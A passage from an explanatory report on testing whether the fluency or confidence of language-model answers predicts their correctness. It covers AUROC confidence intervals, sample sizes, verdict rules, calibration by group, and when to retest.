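Graders should see the question, the answer and a reliable source, but not the fluency score or the model's reasoning. In tests by Tu and colleagues, seeing the reasoning often made judges accept more wrong answers. For social simulations in which language models play people, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends judging the simulated people by records of what they did, such as payments, movements and votes, not by their explanations.

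Even unbiased grading mistakes matter. If a domain has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and graders mislabel a share e of them at random, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(true AUROC − 0.5)

If one label in ten is wrong, a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.66. Having two people grade the same 100 answers independently would give a rough estimate of the label error rate, e.

Some answers can't be scored. Sychev and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers, which were less than 5% of the total. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) could use only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%), and warns that the model's confidence may have been lowest on the rest. An evaluator can check whether missing scores matter by calculating the AUROC twice, first treating every answer without a fluency score as the least fluent and then as the most fluent. If the two results lead to different conclusions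 about the domain, too many scores are missing to draw one.

### Small gaps and simple rivals

Hertwig and colleagues ignored differences in recognition time below 100 milliseconds because people can't reliably notice them. A computer can detect any difference between two scores, but a small one may be noise. If a model gives the same answer seven times out of ten, the standard error of that agreement rate is about 0.14. A question with seven matching replies is therefore practically tied with one that has eight, and the evaluator could require a gap of at least three replies before treating two questions as different.

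Raising the minimum gap usually raises fluency validity but leaves fewer pairs. If fluency is right on 80% of pairs with a large gap, but only 15% of pairs have one, someone who follows fluency on those pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 54.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.50). With a smaller minimum gap, fluency might apply to 80% of pairs and be right on 62% of those, which raises the overall figure to 59.6%. Fluency is more useful in the second case despite its lower validity, but readers can see this only if the evaluator reports how many pairs remain.

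To compare with the base rate, the evaluator checks whether fluent answers are right more often than answers in general. If the evaluator also reads the scores as probabilities, they should be more accurate than stating the base rate every time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

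Doing better than a constant forecast at the base rate is harder than it sounds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models 300 questions from a prediction market, 40% of which resolved to yes. Forecasting a 40% chance of yes on every question would give a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, by about 6%, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting did 80% worse.

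A model can fail this test and still rank its answers well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by always stating 10%. Yet its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled (AUROC 0.714).

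Question difficulty is a more serious rival to fluency as a predictor of correctness. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* argues that a model's confidence shows no sign of self-knowledge specific to that model. If so, an evaluator might learn just as much from how often other models get the question wrong. To check, the evaluator can compute an AUROC for that error rate on the same answers, and another for answer length. If either predicts correctness as well as fluency does, the evaluator should count only pairs of answers that are similar in difficulty or length. If fluency validity falls to 0.5 among these pairs, fluency was adding no information beyond difficulty or length.

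A rival predictor such as length can still be useful. If it predicts errors as well as token entropy does, it is the better choice when the evaluator can't see the model's probabilities.

### How many answers the test needs

An AUROC from a small sample can be far from the true value. A standard approximation for its standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

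where

- A is the AUROC
- n₁ is the number of right answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones
- Q₁ = A/(2 − A)
- Q₀ = 2A²/(1 + A)

With 100 right answers, 100 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₀ is 0.450. The formula gives a standard error of 0.040. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUROC, from 0.52 to 0.68, so fluency predicts correctness better than chance.

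That conclusion may not hold if the domain is one of many tested. An evaluator who tests 14 domains in which fluency does not predict correctness has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of finding at least one interval that excludes 0.5. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by 14. Each interval then extends 2.91 standard errors either way, and the interval for this domain runs from 0.48 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. An evaluator needs about 125 right and 125 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 if only one domain is tested, or about 225 of each per domain if 14 are tested.

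The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. A model that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 1,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers. Compared with a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 800 extra right answers reduce the standard error only from 0.040 to 0.028. With 100 wrong answers, no number of right answers could reduce it below 0.026.

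The study of conjectures had the opposite problem, with only nine successes. By the same formula, the interval around its AUROC of 0.714 runs from about 0.52 to 0.91. The paper also reports a less strict count, in which the model solved 11 of 92 conjectures and the AUROC was 0.660. That interval, from about 0.47 to 0.85, includes chance (0.5). Whether the cue appears to work therefore depends on the rules for counting a conjecture as solved, which is a good reason to fix them in advance.

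Showing that fluency is uninformative takes more data. The evaluator should first choose a band of values too close to chance to matter, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and then show that the interval fits inside it. It is not enough for the interval to include 0.5, as it did in the 81-person experiment on readers. Taillandier and colleagues propose this method, called an equivalence test, for comparing simulations. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies within the band.

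Near an AUROC of 0.5, with n right and n wrong answers, the standard error is about 1/√(6n). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, so fitting it between 0.45 and 0.55 requires n to be at least about 180. Even then, it fits only if the measured AUROC is almost exactly 0.50, which will seldom happen. For an 80% chance of confirming that a useless cue is useless, the evaluator needs about 570 right and 570 wrong answers. Halving the width of the allowed range would roughly quadruple these numbers.

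The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but twenty answers to one question are not, because they share its difficulty. An evaluator with several answers per question should instead resample whole questions. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting AUROC values.

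### Four verdicts

The evaluator should check the band first, because a very large sample can produce an interval such as 0.51 to 0.53, which excludes chance but is too close to it to be useful. The rules, in order, are:

1. If the 90% interval lies inside the band from 0.45 to 0.55, the domain is uninformative.
2. If the whole 95% interval is above 0.5, the domain is valid.
3. If the whole 95% interval is below 0.5, the domain is reversed.
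4. In all other cases, the domain is undecided.

Some invented results show how the rules work for a single domain:

| AUROC | Right and wrong answers | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 and 100 | 0.52–0.68 | Valid |
| 0.52 | 100 and 100 | 0.44–0.60 | Undecided |
| 0.51 | 600 and 600 | 0.48–0.54 | Uninformative |
| 0.42 | 300 and 300 | 0.37–0.47 | Reversed |

The true value could be as high as 0.60, so the estimate of 0.52 isn't enough to conclude that fluency doesn't work. An evaluator who tests several domains should widen all the intervals, including those used to judge fluency uninformative.

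In a valid domain, a developer can let the model answer only when its fluency is high and send the remaining questions to a person or a search tool. In the unfiltered example of 1,000 questions, this filter would cut the error rate from 20% to 11% but also withhold 160 of the 800 right answers. The developer should choose the cut-off on one half of the data and measure the error rate on the other half, because a cut-off nearly always looks best on the data used to choose it.

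Selective answering is most valuable when success is rare and attempts take a lot of resources. In the study of conjectures, the model gave 26 conjectures a probability of at least 0.70 and solved six of them (23%), compared with three of the other 61 (5%). Attempting only those 26 would have cut the number of attempts by 70% and kept two thirds of the solutions.

A fluent answer can still be unsafe after a valid verdict. When a mistake could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, someone should check the source no matter how fluent the answer is.

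In an uninformative domain, users should ignore fluency and treat every answer as having the base rate's chance of being right. A base rate of 98% may be good enough for casual questions, but at 70% each answer that matters needs a source. The evaluator can also test another measure, such as agreement in place of token entropy, or look for parts of the domain where fluency predicts correctness and parts where it misleads. Each new attempt needs fresh questions because it is another test.

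An evaluator should check a reversed result before acting on it. It may come from a filtered set of questions, a score with the wrong sign or a quirk of the answer format, as may have happened with Mistral Small in physics. If it appears again in a new sample, the evaluator should read the fluent wrong answers and look for a cause, such as a popular misconception or a tempting shortcut. Fluent answers in that domain should then be the first to be checked against sources.

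It's risky to reverse the rule and trust hesitant answers, because a reversed domain usually contains some ordinary questions too, and hesitant answers to those are more likely to be wrong.

If it is still unclear whether fluency signals correctness in a domain, the evaluator should collect more data. Until then, users should treat fluency in that domain as uninformative, because relying on a cue that may not work is worse than ignoring it.

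### Domains without an answer key

Many real questions, such as whether a summary of a contract is accurate, have no list of correct answers, but an evaluator can still check a sample by hand. A quick way to do this is to split the answers at the median fluency score and check 60 random answers from each half.

Suppose 54 of the fluent answers are right and 42 of the others. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34, so 120 checks are enough to show that fluency carries some information. Fluency validity, comparing only the two halves, is

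(54 × 18) / (54 × 18 + 42 × 6) = 0.79

An evaluator who checks only the answers that look doubtful won't find out how often the fluent ones are wrong. Even if all 60 fluent answers are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

An evaluator can also measure fluency in a domain that has an answer key, but the result may not carry over to another domain. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model's calibration on one data set doesn't always indicate its calibration on another, especially when the model gets nearly everything right on one of them. Calibration can differ even when the questions are the same and only the language changes. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, remained well calibrated only in English.

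An evaluator who has several labelled domains can estimate this risk by setting the cut-off in one and testing it in the others. If the cut-off fails in half of them, the evaluator has little reason to trust it in an unlabelled domain. The evaluator still needs to check a few texts from the new domain by hand, because the labelled domains may all resemble one another.

Using another language model to grade the answers is cheaper, but the judge may be too lenient toward fluent text. To check for this, an evaluator should have people grade some of the same answers and compare the judge's error rate on fluent answers with its error rate on the rest.

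### Calibrating by group

A single cut-off for a mixed domain can be too lenient for some questions and too strict for others. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence could match its accuracy on average and still be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations.

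Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, as when a question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law. A common method starts with the model's scores and a set of labelled answers. It finds the combination of group and score level with the largest error, weighted by the number of answers, and replaces the score for those answers with their observed accuracy. It repeats this until no large error remains.

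Topic may be the wrong way to group answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) calibrated scores for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. They then examined 87 answers on computer security with scores between 70% and 80%. The average score was 76% and the accuracy was 75%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But the model was right only 50% of the time when its written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% in the other 53 cases.

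Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim, with labels assigned by another language model. On four question sets, this reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibration by topic alone. Calibrating by reasoning alone also made the scores more accurate within topics, even though it didn't use the topics. The model's reasoning evidently contains information about its errors that the question's topic does not.

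Unlike Platt scaling, calibration by group can also improve ranking. If all 87 computer-security answers had a score of 0.76, the AUROC among them would be 0.5. Changing the score to 0.50 for the 34 answers in which the model had considered alternatives, and to 0.91 for the other 53, raises the AUROC to about 0.76. This AUROC is somewhat optimistic because the scores were set and tested on the same answers.

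The evaluator may not know which groups to look for. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the groups specified in advance. For each question, it subtracts the model's confidence from the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It then learns a map on which questions with similar differences lie close together, and averages the differences among neighbours. The model is overconfident in regions where the average is clearly negative. In an artificial data set with three hidden groups, the overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

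They then applied it to 12 base models on four data sets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than in the data as a whole. Those regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that errors in confidence depend on the type of question. Nearly all the models it tested were well calibrated on mathematics, but on questions whose answers nobody could know, they tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right far more often than that.

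All these methods detect miscalibration, not poor ranking, so they can only suggest where fluency might fail. The evaluator still has to compute the AUROC in each suspect region, on questions that were not used to find that region.

Evaluators also need labelled answers that represent the domain. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor calibrated on trivia may do badly on politics. In their tests, each predictor did best on the question set used to calibrate it, though those based on reasoning transferred fairly well to other sets.

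### When to test again

A verdict applies to one model, one prompt and one population of questions. An evaluator should repeat the test after any of these changes:

- a new model version, including a silent update by the provider
- a different prompt, reasoning setting or limit on answer length
- a new group of users, a new language or a new topic in the news
- a change in how the company computes or reports token probabilities

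It helps to use two sets of questions each time, one that stays the same and one drawn from recent use. If the AUROC changes on the fixed set, the cause is the model or its settings. If it changes only on the recent set, the users' questions have probably changed. The fixed set should stay private, because a model that has seen the answers in training will do better on it than on new questions.

Small changes are hard to detect. If two tests each use 100 right and 100 wrong answers, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.056. A fall from 0.65 to 0.57 could easily be due to chance, and only a change of more than about 0.11 would be clear.

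*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for benchmarks to report calibration routinely. If developers also published an AUROC for each domain, with the numbers of right and wrong answers, an evaluator could see where a new version is likely to have changed and test those domains first.

### The Fluency Fallacy index

Taillandier and colleagues have proposed a measure that resembles this procedure. They define the "Fluency Fallacy" as people's failure to tell valid decisions by simulated agents from invalid ones when fluent explanations accompany both. Evaluators rate how plausible each decision seems, and the rules of the simulation determine whether it was valid, for example whether an agent had the money it spent. The index is then

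FF = 1 − AUROC of plausibility for validity

An index of 0.5 means evaluators can't tell valid decisions from invalid ones. Above 0.5, the invalid decisions tend to seem more plausible than the valid ones. Taillandier and colleagues considered using the average plausibility of invalid decisions instead, but rejected it because a lenient evaluator would rate everything highly. They propose the index but have not yet calculated it on data.

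The index is one minus an AUROC, so the same sample sizes and intervals apply. With 100 valid and 100 invalid decisions, an index of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.48. The paper doesn't set a minimum sample size or a range of index values for calling evaluators unable to tell valid decisions from invalid ones, so the four verdicts could be a useful addition.

The main difference is that the procedure uses a direct measure of fluency as its cue, whereas the index uses people's ratings of plausibility, which also depend on what they know and how carefully they read. Evaluators who rated decisions at random would have an index of 0.5 even if fluency did not influence them.

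A low index also doesn't show that people are resisting fluency. If fluency predicts validity with an AUROC of 0.70 in one domain and evaluators rate plausibility by fluency alone, the index is 0.30. If the same evaluators move to a domain where fluency doesn't predict validity, the index rises to 0.50 even though they are judging in the same way. To find out why it rose, a researcher would have to measure fluency separately and calculate both how well it predicts validity and how closely the ratings follow it.
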